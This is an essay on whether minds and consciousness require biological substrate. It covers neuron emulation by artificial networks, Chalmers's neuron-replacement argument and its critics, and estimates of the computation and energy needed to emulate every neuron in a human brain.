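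A defender of the capacity view has to name a capacity, show that consciousness needs it and show that computers cannot have it. Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone has done so. Most leading scientific candidates, such as monitoring one's own mental states or integrating large amounts of information, look like things an ordinary computer could do. NMDA spikes have not yet provided a better candidate. They help a model neuron compute exclusive-or and parity and classify images, but small artificial networks can also compute exclusive-or and parity.

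The material view avoids this difficulty but has others. Schwitzgebel, drawing on work with Jeremy Pober, argues that sophisticated aliens made of many different materials have probably evolved, and that it would be arbitrary to suppose that only we, or we and a few others, are conscious. A biological naturalist who allows some variation in material must then explain why a computer chip differs too much. This argument has less force against Saad's requirement if "biological" means living, rather than made of our particular molecules, because aliens that evolved would presumably be alive.

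Schwitzgebel's other objection is that the material view separates consciousness from psychology. On that view, two systems could learn, talk, cooperate and plan equally well while only one of them was conscious. He does not call this impossible, but he thinks it needs an argument.

Godfrey-Smith (2026), in *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness*, takes biological naturalism to claim that a brain does different things from a computer because of what it is made of. He rejects the version on which two systems could do exactly the same things, internally and externally, and differ in consciousness. He notes that besides the spikes that pass between neurons, the brain has slower electrical rhythms that span large parts of it, in which ions move back and forth across cell membranes. On his account, a computer can reproduce the network of spikes in its hardware, but it would only represent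 the rhythms.

The evidence that the rhythms matter is mixed. Different rhythms accompany sleep, waking, attention and anaesthesia in people, and similar associations appear in flies, bees and octopuses. Martyna Grabowska and colleagues could tell from one rhythm which object a fly was attending to, and the rhythm changed when they used a reward circuit in the fly's brain to switch its attention. That experiment changed attention and observed the rhythm, so it does not show that the rhythm had any effect. The evidence is more direct in people, where a device on the scalp that made one slow rhythm more synchronous improved performance in memory tasks. Godfrey-Smith acknowledges that many neuroscientists regard the rhythms as by-products.

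An NMDA spike is a step in a branch's response, but it is also a flow of ions across a membrane, which the 2021 network does not contain. If Godfrey-Smith is right, the network left out something that no score for spike prediction would measure. Schwitzgebel places him with the capacity view, but Godfrey-Smith's essay is closer to the other view, because it suggests that a nervous system may make only a fine-grained difference to cognition but a large one to felt experience.

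The neuroscientist Anil Seth gives a longer list of properties that might tie consciousness to life. Kleiner replies in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of them may not be unique to living systems. The same worry applies to NMDA spikes, because an electronic memory cell also holds its state through positive feedback, which amplifies a small change until the circuit settles at one of two stable voltages.

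### What evidence from single neurons could settle

Medium independence is the easiest thesis to test on a living cell. Electrophysiologists already use the dynamic clamp, in which a computer reads a cell's voltage through an electrode, calculates the current that a particular channel would pass and injects it, thousands of times a second. An experimenter could block the NMDA receptors on one branch with a drug and supply their current from Jahr and Stevens's formula. If the branch again responded superlinearly, the substitute would have filled the receptors' electrical role in a different medium. The injected current would not replace the calcium that normally enters through the receptors, so if the synapses failed to strengthen with use, that would indicate a role the substitute had not filled.

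The capacity view would gain support if living neurons did something that no artificial system could approximate. Simulated neurons cannot show this, because a computer produces their behaviour. Researchers would have to record a living neuron's inputs and outputs and find that larger emulators stopped improving while their accuracy was still well below the limit set by the neuron's own consistency. They could measure that consistency by giving the neuron the same input many times and checking how well one response predicts the next. Without this check, they might mistake random failures of transmitter release for a capacity that computers lack.

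To test Block's thesis or the material view, an experimenter would need to change the mechanism while keeping its role the same. Ujfalussy and colleagues came close in simulation, where changing the ratio of NMDA to AMPA conductance had little effect on how the voltage at the cell body fluctuated under lifelike input. In a person, such a change would have to leave the output of every neuron the same. The person's speech would then be the same too, so they could not report a difference in experience even if there was one. Philosophers have a well-known thought experiment based on this point, in which artificial parts replace neurons one at a time. Drugs that alter experience are no substitute, because they also alter which neurons fire, as *Does consciousness require biology?* notes about psychedelics.

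Studies of single neurons provide the least evidence about Saad's requirement. Every neuron researchers record from is alive, so its role and its biological material always occur together. A device that played the same role without the biological material would separate the two, but researchers would need an independent way to find out whether the device was conscious.

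## The argument from neuronal complexity to substrate dependence

Someone could accept any of these theses about substrate while believing that neurons are simple. Several writers nevertheless treat the complexity of neurons as a reason to think that minds need living tissue. Put together, their reasoning makes this argument:

1. A real neuron computes far more than an artificial unit.
2. The extra computation matters to the mind.
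3. Nothing non-biological can supply it.
4. Therefore, minds need biology.

The conclusion follows only if "the extra computation" means the same thing in every step of the argument, but the writers who support the different steps have different things in mind.

### Support for each premise

The biologist Tecumseh Fitch gives the fullest defence of the claim that neurons compute far more than artificial units. In *Cellular computation and cognition*, he estimates that a single neuron has roughly the processing capacity of an entire neural network from the 1990s. Dendrites supply only part of this capacity. Signalling proteins inside the cell store and transmit information, and proteins called transcription factors switch genes on and off, acting in combination like logic gates. All cells have this machinery, and single-celled organisms learn without any synapses.

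Fitch also argues that a cell's genes could hold a large memory. He counts about 1,600 transcription factors in humans, treats each as on or off, and finds vastly more possible combinations than there are synapses in the brain. But this compares combinations of switches with individual synapses. Measured in bits, 1,600 switches hold 200 bytes, while he estimates that one neuron's synaptic weights hold 1 to 10 kilobytes. Histones, the proteins around which DNA winds, could hold much more, though he adds that the small number of transcription factors severely limits the states a cell can reach. The evidence for extra computation is stronger for dendrites, which researchers have both recorded and simulated.

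On whether the extra computation matters, Fitch cites experiments in which researchers stimulated single neurons in the touch area of rats' cortex. The rats responded as if they had felt something after an average of only 14 spikes from one neuron, in a region of about 2 million. So a single neuron's output can affect an animal's behavior. The experiments don't show that the output has to come from elaborate dendrites, since the researchers produced the spikes with an electrode.

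*Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (Cao, 2022) argues that many brain activities besides spikes play crucial roles. Evolution has intertwined the brain's information processing with its metabolism. For example, ATP carries energy inside cells and also serves as a signal between them. A substitute for a neuron would have to do all these jobs at once, which rules out many more materials than doing one job would. Cao's claim is about whether another material could have the brain's functional organisation. She leaves open whether that organisation is enough for consciousness.

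Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, focuses more on electrical activity that spans many cells. He says an experience is a whole, with something at the centre of attention, and mood and bodily awareness in the background. We would expect this unity if experience depends on large-scale patterns of activity that every sense can disturb. Block objected that electric lights flicker at frequencies that might affect such patterns, yet have no obvious effect on experience. Godfrey-Smith calls this a good question and leaves it unanswered.

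In the online essay *It's time to say goodbye to "functionally equivalent artificial neurons"*, Parra (2025) argues that nothing else can do a neuron's job. He once relied on the idea of equivalent artificial neurons as a reason to care about digital minds. He now points out that neurons influence each other through electric fields, which standard network models leave out, and that the physical medium determines how fast a computation runs. A self-driving car that takes seconds to recognise a pedestrian is not equivalent to one that takes milliseconds. He thinks anyone who wants to ignore such processes has to show that they don't matter.

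Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, comes closest to concluding that minds depend on their substrate. He makes a case that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. One of his reasons is that a neuron's activity may be inseparable from what it does to stay alive. He cites research by Chintaluri and Vogels suggesting that some spikes protect a neuron from a build-up of damaging chemicals. Seth presents his case as plausible and does not claim to have proved that a conscious machine is impossible.

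The complexity measured in single neurons comes largely from NMDA receptors and appears in the timing of spikes. Seth's argument is based on self-maintenance, Godfrey-Smith's on activity across many cells, and Parra's partly on electric fields. Emulating a neuron with a five-layer or eight-layer network does not show whether any of these matters to the mind. The result supports the argument for substrate dependence only if the spike-timing function itself is what matters.

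### A circuit of 1,000 neurons

If a mind requires the extra computation that single neurons perform, the claim that nothing non-biological can supply it conflicts with the emulation result, in which a seven-layer artificial network of 896 units reproduced the output of a simulated rat pyramidal neuron. An engineer modeling a circuit of 1,000 such neurons could replace each one with a single artificial unit, with one of these networks, or with an ELM neuron, which has 20 memory units and 40 hidden units.

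| | 1,000 artificial units | 1,000 seven-layer emulators | 1,000 ELM neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units in total | 1,000 | 896,000 | 60,000 |
| Weights, if each neuron has its own copy | 1 million | 7.5 billion | 53 million |
| AUC for one neuron's spikes | 0.93 at best | 0.991 | 0.991 |

The score for the single unit overstates how well an ordinary unit would do, because the model tested has a fading memory of past inputs, which an ordinary unit lacks. The count of a million weights is correct only if every unit connects to every other.

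The emulators need fewer separate weights than the table suggests. If all 1,000 neurons are of the same type, they can share one set of 7.5 million weights. The neurons then differ in which axon feeds which of the 1,278 inputs. Specifying this takes about 1.3 million connections, not many more than the number of weights in the 1,000-unit network. Most of the extra parameters describe how any cell of this type processes its inputs.

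Unlike the 1,000-unit network, the circuit of emulators can represent where on a neuron an input arrives, so it responds differently to clustered and scattered inputs, as the simulated neurons do. The circuit consists entirely of weighted sums and fixed nonlinear functions, so at this level of detail, simple units together reproduce the neuron's sensitivity to input location, which a single unit lacks.

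The copy would not be perfect. At the threshold used in the 2021 study, each emulator produces about two false spikes a second, while the real neuron fires about once a second. Suppose that every neuron excites every other through one synapse. A neuron would normally receive about 1,000 signals a second from the circuit, as part of the 8,000 excitatory signals a second in Beniaguev's simulations. If all the false spikes were added to the real ones, the total would rise by 25% to 10,000, and the whole circuit would become too active. An engineer could raise the threshold until each emulator fired at the right average rate, but it would then miss some real spikes and still produce some false ones. The 2021 study tested one neuron at a time, with input that did not depend on the emulator's own output, so it does not show how far such errors would spread in a circuit.

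A defender of the argument could point out that the emulator copied a simulated neuron and that a living one might do more. But anyone who cites the figures of five to eight layers and 896 units as evidence that neurons are complex is relying on the same simulation, which itself ran on a computer. Recordings from slices are independent evidence that dendrites are nonlinear, but they don't show that a computer could not reproduce what dendrites do.

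Seth raises a different objection, that a simulation of something usually lacks that thing's properties, as when a computer simulates rain without making anything wet. He makes an exception for intelligence because it is mainly a matter of what a system does, so an accurate enough simulation may actually be intelligent. Turning input spikes into output spikes is also something a system does, so the emulator has that ability rather than merely representing it. Whether that ability has anything to do with experience depends on whether computation is enough for consciousness, which the emulation result cannot settle.

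### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

The thought experiment in which artificial parts replace a person's neurons one at a time is an attempt to settle whether minds depend on their substrate. Cao quotes a 1980 version in which Zenon Pylyshyn imagined chips replacing a person's brain cells, each with the same input/output function as the original cell. He wrote that you would in all likelihood "just keep right on speaking exactly as you are doing ...".

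*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) presents the neuron-replacement argument as an induction, and treats it as an objection to be answered. The argument is that replacing one neuron makes a negligible difference, so consciousness stays the same. Repeating the step until no neurons are left preserves function every time, so the final silicon brain must be conscious. In this form the argument is weak, because many negligible differences can add up to a large one, just as removing one grain of sand at a time eventually leaves no heap.

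David Chalmers gives a stronger version in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). He defines a system's functional organisation as its components, the states each can be in, and the rules by which those states depend on one another and on input from outside. According to his principle of organisational invariance, any system with the same functional organisation as a conscious one, at a fine enough grain, has the same experiences. A grain is fine enough if it determines how the system is disposed to behave. Chalmers thinks the level of neurons is probably fine enough for a brain, and that a coarser level might be.

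To defend the principle, he supposes that it is false and that a silicon duplicate of him, called Robot, behaves exactly as he does but feels nothing. He then imagines a series of systems between himself and Robot. In the first, a chip replaces one neuron, with transducers that convert electrical and chemical signals into digital ones and back. In the next, chips replace two neighbouring neurons and communicate directly with each other, and the replacements continue until only chips remain.

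Over the series, experience must either vanish suddenly or fade. If it vanished suddenly, swapping one neuron could switch a whole field of experience on and off, and Chalmers points out that no known law of nature has such a jump. If it faded, there would be a person partway through the series, whom he calls Joe. At a basketball game, Joe praises the bright red uniforms while experiencing a pale pink, and complains of a throbbing headache while feeling a slight twinge. Joe is conscious and rational, but wrong about nearly everything he experiences. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes the chips would preserve experience. He presents this as an argument about plausibility, not a proof.

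Some theories, such as integrated information theory, accept a case like Joe's. According to this theory, which Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch defend, consciousness depends on Φ, a measure of how integrated a system's causal structure is. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) considers a version of the case in which tiny robots send each neuron's inputs to an external computer, which simulates the neuron and returns its output. According to the theory, Φ would gradually fall to almost nothing as the simulated neurons took over, yet the person would go on insisting that he was conscious. Anyone with independent reasons to believe the theory will think that Joe is possible.

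Block replies, according to both Seth and Godfrey-Smith, that the argument assumes what it is meant to prove. If experience depends on the substrate, then replacing the substrate changes experience, whatever the person says. Seth adds that people can fail to notice changes in their experience. But the familiar examples involve people whose attention is elsewhere, and Chalmers explicitly sets aside cases of distraction. It would be much stranger for Joe to misjudge his headache even while concentrating on it.

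### The emulator as a prosthesis

Chalmers assumes chips that do exactly what neurons do. The 2021 emulator is the closest thing to such a chip for a cortical neuron, so we can ask what would happen if it replaced a real neuron.

Within the 153 milliseconds of input that it tracks, the prosthesis would respond much as the neuron does, with spikes off by about 3 milliseconds. A neighbouring neuron that added up inputs with a time constant of 20 milliseconds would count each spike about 15% too heavily or too lightly. A branch that relies on NMDA receptors would hardly be affected, because inputs there cooperate over tens of milliseconds.

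Neighbouring neurons that respond to the order of their inputs would lose more. Suppose nine prosthetic neurons excite nine synapses along one branch at intervals of 5 milliseconds, with independent timing errors that follow a bell curve. The error in the interval between two consecutive inputs then has a standard deviation of 3.1 × √2, or about 4.4 milliseconds. About one consecutive pair in eight would arrive in the wrong order, so a sequence of nine would have about one pair reversed but would still run mostly in the right direction.

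Other signals would disappear, because the emulator predicts only the voltage at the cell body and the spikes that leave along the axon. Cao notes that some dendrites release transmitter in response to local spikes that rarely affect the cell body. A neighbour that depends on this transmitter would stop receiving it. A cell connected to the neuron by a gap junction, a channel through which molecules pass directly from one neuron to another, would stop receiving those molecules. The prosthesis would not produce the neuron's electric field either. And if some spikes protect the neuron from damaging chemicals, the emulator could not predict them without information about the cell's metabolism, which it was not given.

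The 2021 emulator's synapses are also fixed, so a brain made of such prostheses might hold a conversation for a few seconds but would not form a lasting memory of it. By Chalmers's own standard, this failure is serious enough that the emulator cannot serve as the chip in his argument, because a person's behavioral dispositions include the disposition to learn.

Godfrey-Smith thinks no such chip could exist, because functional similarity is a matter of degree and different hardware could not duplicate a brain's function perfectly. A chip might respond a millisecond late or let slightly different amounts of charge through. As more neurons are replaced, these differences accumulate in the brain and in the person's behaviour. Joe would no longer say exactly what the original person says, so his experience could fade without the strange mismatch that Chalmers found implausible. According to Seth,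 Godfrey-Smith made a similar case in 2016, naming metabolism, electromagnetic fields and fine timing as sources of the differences.

Chalmers had anticipated part of this in his 1996 book *The Conscious Mind*. He argued that because neurons are noisy, the result of any operation falls within a band of possibilities, and a duplicate's result only has to fall within the same band. Godfrey-Smith answers that a neuron's activity also changes the neuron, so it never responds to the same stimulus twice in the same way. These effects compound over time, and comparing single operations misses them.

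The 3-millisecond figure cannot show which of them is right about the emulator. Every input to the simulated neuron had a fixed effect, so the simulation had no noise to compare the error with. If a living neuron's spikes varied by 3 milliseconds when it received the same input twice, the prosthesis would be as reliable as the neuron over short periods. Godfrey-Smith's objection about accumulated change would remain, and a better model of how neurons change would answer it.

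Godfrey-Smith's objection removes a reason to believe that experience survives replacement, but gives no reason to believe that experience is lost. If small changes in function bring small changes in experience, a close enough copy should have nearly the same experience as the original. He allows that his objection doesn't rule out an ordinary computer reproducing everything important.

### A function that keeps growing

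Against the replacement argument, Cao argues that the function a chip has to match keeps growing. A neuron's changes to its own state affect how it responds to later inputs, so they are part of its output too. The speed of its responses matters because behaviour has to keep up with the world. Astrocytes, a kind of glial cell, regulate synapses and directly control some behaviours in fruit flies. Cao also gives the example of nitric oxide, a signalling molecule that passes freely through cell membranes. In Seth's summary, a silicon neuron would have to detect it, or a simulated version of it, at an infeasible number of locations.

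Functionalists answer that any further processes found in neurons are just more functions to include. Chalmers anticipates the objection in the case of glial cells, saying that if they matter, they count as components of the organisation, and chips will replace them as well. Mitchell Porter gives the same answer in a comment on Parra's essay, although he favours theories in which the physical substrate matters and so has no stake in defending functionalism. He thinks that the hidden processes of neurons do not challenge the computational theory of mind, and only require a simulation "a little more fine-grained than we used to believe necessary". Parra replied that this argument depends heavily on the words "a little more". If consciousness is itself a physical substance or field, leaving out any finer detail means leaving out consciousness.

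Parra's reply assumes that consciousness is a kind of stuff, so it will not persuade anyone who doubts that. Cao's position doesn't depend on this assumption. She remains a functionalist, and says that functionalism doesn't require minds to be possible in many materials. But she accepts that a very fine-grained functionalism pushes towards a "biologically chauvinistic" view, on which only creatures built much like us have minds. If the functions a mind needs include how particular molecules diffuse and bind, very few materials could perform them.

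According to Chalmers's principle, the same organisation brings the same experience, but the principle doesn't specify which materials can have that organisation. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle would still be true if the laws of nature allowed only neurons, glia and similar cells to have the required organisation. Chalmers and Cao could therefore both be right. Their disagreement would then be about chemistry and engineering, including how much computing a detailed enough simulation would take.

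The function can grow only so far and still affect what people say about their minds. In another comment on Parra's essay, Derek Shiller observed that beliefs about consciousness are large-scale events in the brain. If those beliefs respond to the facts about consciousness, whatever consciousness consists of must have large-scale effects. He was objecting to quantum theories, but the point applies to any process an emulator leaves out. If nitric oxide or an electric field eventually changes when neurons fire, it is part of the function, and a better emulator would have to include it. If a process never changes when neurons fire, a person without it would say the same things, including that they are conscious. Someone who thinks such a process is essential to experience has to accept a case like Joe's.

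Parra replied that the mechanism connecting quantum effects to beliefs would probably not be obvious, but this reply does not explain how the mechanism works.

A defender of substrate dependence could instead say that the physical process matters as well as the function. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* gives a precise way to state this. A simulation shares a mathematical structure with its target. A duplicate also has the measurable properties that a model of the target specifies, and works by the same causal processes. For example, in a biophysical model the variables are membrane voltages and the processes are flows of ions. The 2021 network has numbers that stand for the voltage at the cell body, but no membrane, so it is at most a simulation.

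But a duplicate in this sense need not be alive. In 1991, Misha Mahowald and Rodney Douglas built an analogue circuit that responded to an input current with the same pattern of spikes as a neuron from the cortex. More recently, Keene and colleagues connected an organic electronic device directly to cells that release dopamine, and the dopamine produced lasting changes in the connection, like those in a living synapse. According to *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, analogue chips of this general kind could duplicate neural structures relative to simple models of neural computation. They are far from duplicating a cortical neuron with its dendrites, but they already make it doubtful that only biology could supply the physical features.

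Nonliving systems can also depend on a particular material. Seth describes experiments in which Adrian Thompson used evolutionary algorithms to configure electronic chips. Some configurations used the position of components relative to the chip's power supply, and others worked only at certain room temperatures. A neuron's function could be tied just as closely to its material, but showing that the material has to be living would take a further argument.

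Seth and Godfrey-Smith both leave room for conscious machines. Godfrey-Smith thinks that a conscious machine would need large-scale electrical activity like a brain's, but that it might not have to be alive or made of the same materials. Seth expects machine consciousness to become more plausible as machines become more like brains or more like living things. They support the premise that present-day digital computers cannot supply what matters for a mind, which implies only that minds need something other than those computers.

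### Are artificial units only cruder?

The opposing reading is that neurons and artificial units differ in how much each one does, and that this has no bearing on which materials can support a mind. The main evidence for it is the emulation result and the fall from 896 units per neuron to 60 when Spieler and colleagues gave their model a memory, which suggests that the gap is a matter of design. Cao, too, is agnostic or even optimistic about reproducing very specific abilities under restricted conditions, because these depend on fewer of the brain's properties. She cites artificial networks that reproduce some typical responses of animals within a plausible margin of error.

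Anyone who holds this reading has to explain why spike timing is the right grain of description. One answer uses Chalmers's standard that the grain must be fine enough to determine behaviour. Neurons move muscles through spikes, so the pattern of spikes determines what a person does next. But a description of groups of neurons might predict behaviour equally well, in which case most of the complexity of single neurons would be irrelevant to the mind. Behaviour over months also depends on changes in synapses, so a description of spikes alone would be too coarse to determine it.

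Seth discusses a more exact test, though his aim is to cast doubt on substrate independence. A level of description is informationally closed if knowing the finer details would not improve predictions at that level. Computer software is closed by design, since a programmer can predict what a program will do without knowing the voltages in the chip. For neurons, the question is whether adding dendritic voltages, chemical signals and everything else to the record of past spikes would improve predictions of future spikes.

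The emulation result is evidence that spikes are nearly closed over short periods, since the network used only the times of recent inputs. Over days, slow changes in the cell would break the closure. Seth doubts that evolved systems are closed in general, because evolution reuses parts in ways that engineers avoid.

So the spike-timing grain is easier to defend for a moment of thought than for a lifetime. If experience at a given moment depends only on what the brain is doing at about that time, short-term closure may be enough. But closure concerns prediction, and even a complete forecast of every spike would not show that experience depends on the spikes rather than on the ion flows beneath them. Someone who says that units are only cruder than neurons needs a reason to choose spikes, just as Seth needs a reason to choose living cells.

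The hardware raises a similar difficulty. Seth reports another argument by Shiller, who thinks functionalists have to restrict what counts as a part of a system, since otherwise even a bucket of water could briefly have the organisation of a brain. One restriction is that each part must play its role through its own causal powers. Shiller argues that current neural network models do not meet these restrictions. A graphics processor that runs the seven-layer network has no separate physical part for each of the 896 units, because the same circuits calculate one unit after another. Using one chip per neuron, as in Chalmers's version of the replacement, would at least give each neuron a physical counterpart, which a single computer simulating the whole brain would not do.

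The other question is why the success of artificial networks at tasks should bear on consciousness at all. Cao warns against inferring that two systems use the same process because they give the same answer. People will accept a chess program's move as the same answer whether the program shows it on a screen, says it aloud or moves a piece, but that doesn't show that the same process produced it. For example, a trained model neuron and a small network of threshold units both compute parity, but in quite different ways.

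Task success therefore only partly supports the opposing reading. Networks of simple units already do many things that once only brains could do, which counts against the claim that intelligent behaviour needs complicated neurons. Seth accepts this for intelligence. But functionalism is a claim about how a system's states are organised, and a network that gives the right answers may be organised nothing like a brain. The emulators are better evidence for functionalism because a circuit of them keeps the brain's organisation neuron by neuron, at least for the features they reproduce.

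Task success could be relevant to whether a system is conscious, depending on the theory of consciousness. If being conscious of something is just access consciousness, in Block's sense, then a system that passes tests of reasoning, deciding and reporting has some of what the theory requires. Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues took this general approach in a review of the prospects for conscious AI, comparing AI systems with theories that treat consciousness as a matter of computation. They said explicitly that their conclusions depend on the assumption that consciousness is computational.

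## Whether emulating every neuron is feasible

Someone can accept that a silicon equivalent of the brain is possible in principle and still deny that anyone could build one. Feasibility depends on how much computation, memory and energy the equivalent would need, and more complex neurons take more resources to emulate.

### Practical medium independence

Chirimuuta finds medium independence in principle an unhelpful notion for brains, because a process could qualify and still need "a data centre the size of Asia". She proposes a stricter one. The functioning of a system is practically medium independent only if it meets two conditions:

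1. There is a formal description of the system that people could feasibly implement in a fundamentally different material.
2. That description is rich enough to account for all the system's functional capacities that researchers have observed.

By her definition, living cells and silicon chips are fundamentally different materials. "Feasible" means possible under the laws of nature with the resources humans can reasonably expect to have, leaving aside speculative technology. For the brain, she counts only cognitive capacities, not jobs such as maintaining the cell membrane.

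The two conditions are hard to meet together, since a richer description accounts for more but is harder to implement. Chirimuuta thinks that ordinary computers meet both. Nobody could build one of Charles Babbage's mechanical computers big and fast enough to run Microsoft Word, but she sees no reason why engineers could not build a computer from chemical components quite different from today's. In her view, current artificial networks that model brain areas meet only the first condition, because they leave out chemical signalling and learn at very different rates from animals. A model that included the molecules might meet the second condition, but she thinks it would be impractical to run at scale.

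### The resource argument

Chirimuuta argues from evolution that no description of the brain meets both conditions. In her account, nervous systems evolved under tight limits on energy and material. The human brain is about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy. Larger nervous systems also help animals survive, so natural selection favoured brains that could signal more with less energy and material.

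Signalling is most efficient when it uses the properties a material already has. Chirimuuta gives the example of a person who signals with one forearm. The arm conveys one bit if it can only be up or down, and four bits if an observer can tell 16 angles apart. But the four-bit code depends on how an elbow moves, so it is harder to transfer to another object, such as a flag that can only be raised or lowered.

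She uses this example to explain a 1998 comparison of analogue and digital computing by the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar. He showed that analogue systems can in principle use much less energy and fewer components, while digital systems are much better at keeping signals clear of noise. If noise leaves 16 distinguishable voltages on a wire, one analogue wire carries four bits, which would take four digital wires. Carrying eight bits takes four more digital wires, but the analogue wire would need 256 distinguishable voltages, and therefore 16 times less noise. Averaging reduces noise only by the square root of the number of readings, so this would take 256 readings. Analogue signalling is therefore more efficient than digital at low precision but less efficient at high precision.

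Neurons seem to work at low precision. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, collects estimates of 6 to 7 bits for a neuron's membrane voltage and at least 4.7 bits for the strength of a synapse.

Chirimuuta infers that evolution used as many properties of living cells as it could. She cites the neuroscientists Peter Sterling and Simon Laughlin, who argue that most signalling in the brain consists of local chemical reactions, which take few resources, and that neurons use spikes, which take more, for signals that must travel far or arrive at a precise time. Dendrites also seem to save resources. Makarov and colleagues describe a model of the hippocampus in which the network needed significantly fewer neurons to encode a memory when its fast-spiking inhibitory cells had nonlinear dendrites.

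A short description of the brain can be transferred to another material only if most of the physical details it omits make no difference to the function. The brain would not be using those details to signal, and Chirimuuta thinks evolution would not have left so much capacity unused. A description sparse enough to implement elsewhere will therefore miss some of what the brain does. She claims only that a brain whose function was independent of its material would be far less efficient, not that brains use resources perfectly. The 2024 forum post *Is the mind a program?* makes a similar argument, adding that natural selection builds new mechanisms out of old ones instead of adding separate modules.

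This last step is the weakest, because a process can make full use of its material and still have a short description. The NMDA receptor relies on the charge of a magnesium ion and the shape of a pore, which require very little from the cell. Jahr and Stevens nevertheless described the magnesium block with a single exponential formula. The ion's other properties matter only through the terms of that formula, so a programmer doesn't need to simulate them.

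Noise also limits how much detail can matter. If a cell responds differently each time it receives the same input, differences much smaller than that variation carry little information. Chirimuuta accepts that the need to manage noise restricts how many properties a brain can exploit. She also cites a study in which an extremely simplified model of part of the cortex did surprisingly well compared with a detailed one, and says that neuroscientists still disagree about how much detail a model can leave out. Her argument gives a reason to expect material details to matter, but experiments are needed to find out how many do.

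### Energy and materials

The philosopher Paul Thagard also argues from energy in *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism* (2022). He reasons that real information processing depends on energy and energy depends on material, so information processing depends on material and substrate independence is false. He admits that the argument is not strictly deductive, because "depends on" may not carry over from one step to the next, so he concludes only that substrate independence fails in some important real cases.

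Thagard uses "A depends on B" to mean that changes in B cause important changes in A. He is clearly right in that sense, because moving a computation to another material changes its speed and energy use. But most defenders of substrate independence claim only that another material could carry out the same process, not that it could do so as fast or with as little energy.

Thagard replies that differences in energy use can become differences in kind. An animal that can't find enough food dies, and owners discard a computer that uses too much electricity. He also accepts the view that cooking allowed humans to evolve larger brains by making food easier to digest. These limits explain which brains evolved. If the human brain used a megawatt instead of 20 watts, one person would need as much food as about 10,000 people, but an ordinary data centre can use several megawatts.

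Estimates of the power that a brain-sized artificial network would need vary enormously:

- Thagard cites an estimate by Chris Eliasmith and Terry Stewart of half a gigawatt on the computers of 2020, about as much as a nuclear power station produces.
- He also describes IBM's TrueNorth, a neuromorphic chip, meaning one with a brain-like design. It has a million artificial neurons and uses 70 milliwatts. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would use about 6 kilowatts, though these are point neurons with only 256 inputs each.
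- A commenter on *Brain efficiency much more than you wanted to know* suggests about 1 kilowatt, provided that 1,000 copies of the network run on 1,000 graphics processors and share one set of weights.

The highest of the three figures is 500,000 times the lowest. None of them includes the dendrites of real neurons, so they don't show what dendrites would add.

### A count for 86 billion neurons

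The emulators of single neurons make a rough calculation possible. The branch version of the ELM neuron, from *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, has 8,104 parameters. Suppose that every neuron in the brain needs one such model, and that each parameter takes one multiplication and one addition every millisecond. The total is

86 × 10⁹ neurons × 8,104 parameters × 2 operations × 1,000 steps a second ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second

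For comparison, Nvidia's H100, a processor common in AI data centres, has a rated peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision and uses up to 700 watts. The table shows how the result changes with the emulator:

| Emulator | Parameters per neuron | Operations a second, whole brain | H100 processors, at peak speed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELM neuron with branches | 8,104 | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | 1,400 | 1 megawatt |
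| ELM neuron | 53,000 | 9.1 × 10¹⁸ | 9,100 | 6 megawatts |
| Convolutional network (2021) | about 10 million | 1.7 × 10²¹ | 1.7 million | 1.2 gigawatts |

By 2025, the largest AI companies were running clusters of 100,000 or more such processors. A cluster of 100,000 has a peak speed of about 10²⁰ operations a second, about 70 times what the smallest emulator needs. The 2021 convolutional network would need 17 such clusters. A feasibility estimate based on that network alone would therefore have been far too pessimistic, because most of the computation it required came from its design and not from the neuron.

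Carlsmith's estimates are lower. He thinks that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second could plausibly match the brain's performance on tasks, that 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that the brain's abilities require more than 10²¹. He starts from the signals that arrive at synapses, assuming 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses that each receive 0.1 to 1 signals a second. At one operation per signal, that comes to 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ operations a second. The emulators repeat their whole calculation every millisecond, even when no signal has arrived.

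Carlsmith estimates the computation needed to do the tasks a brain does, which a system could do without reproducing any particular neuron's spikes. The 1.4 × 10¹⁸ figure is for reproducing the spikes of every neuron, which is closer to what a functionalist would want if they worry that a mind may depend on such fine detail.

Daniel Kokotajlo attempted the same calculation in the comments on St Jules (2021), *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons to simulate a single biological neuron*. He guessed that the 2021 network had 100,000 parameters, which was about 100 times too low, and from this he got 10⁸ operations a second for each neuron. He multiplied by 10¹¹ neurons and reported a total of 10¹⁷, but the product is 10¹⁹.

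Geoffrey Irving raised two further problems in the same discussion. Nobody had tested how many biological neurons it takes to imitate one artificial unit, and that number might also be large simply because the two work differently. Irving also saw no reason to think that the computation needed per neuron stays the same as the number of neurons grows. A network trained to imitate a whole circuit might need fewer units per neuron than one trained to imitate a single cell, in which case multiplying the single-cell figure by 86 billion overstates the total.

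### Synapses, memory and learning

The count uses 1,278 synapses per neuron, but Carlsmith gives 1,000 to 10,000 as the usual range. Using more synapses adds little arithmetic. In the branch version, all synaptic traces fade at the same rate, so a program can fade each branch total as a whole and add to it only when a signal arrives. These updates take about 100 operations per millisecond if a neuron receives 16,000 signals a second, as in Beniaguev's simulations, and each signal reaches three or four of the overlapping branches. The remaining 3,600 parameters take about another 7,200. The whole brain would then need about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, less than half the original figure, even with 10,000 synapses per neuron.

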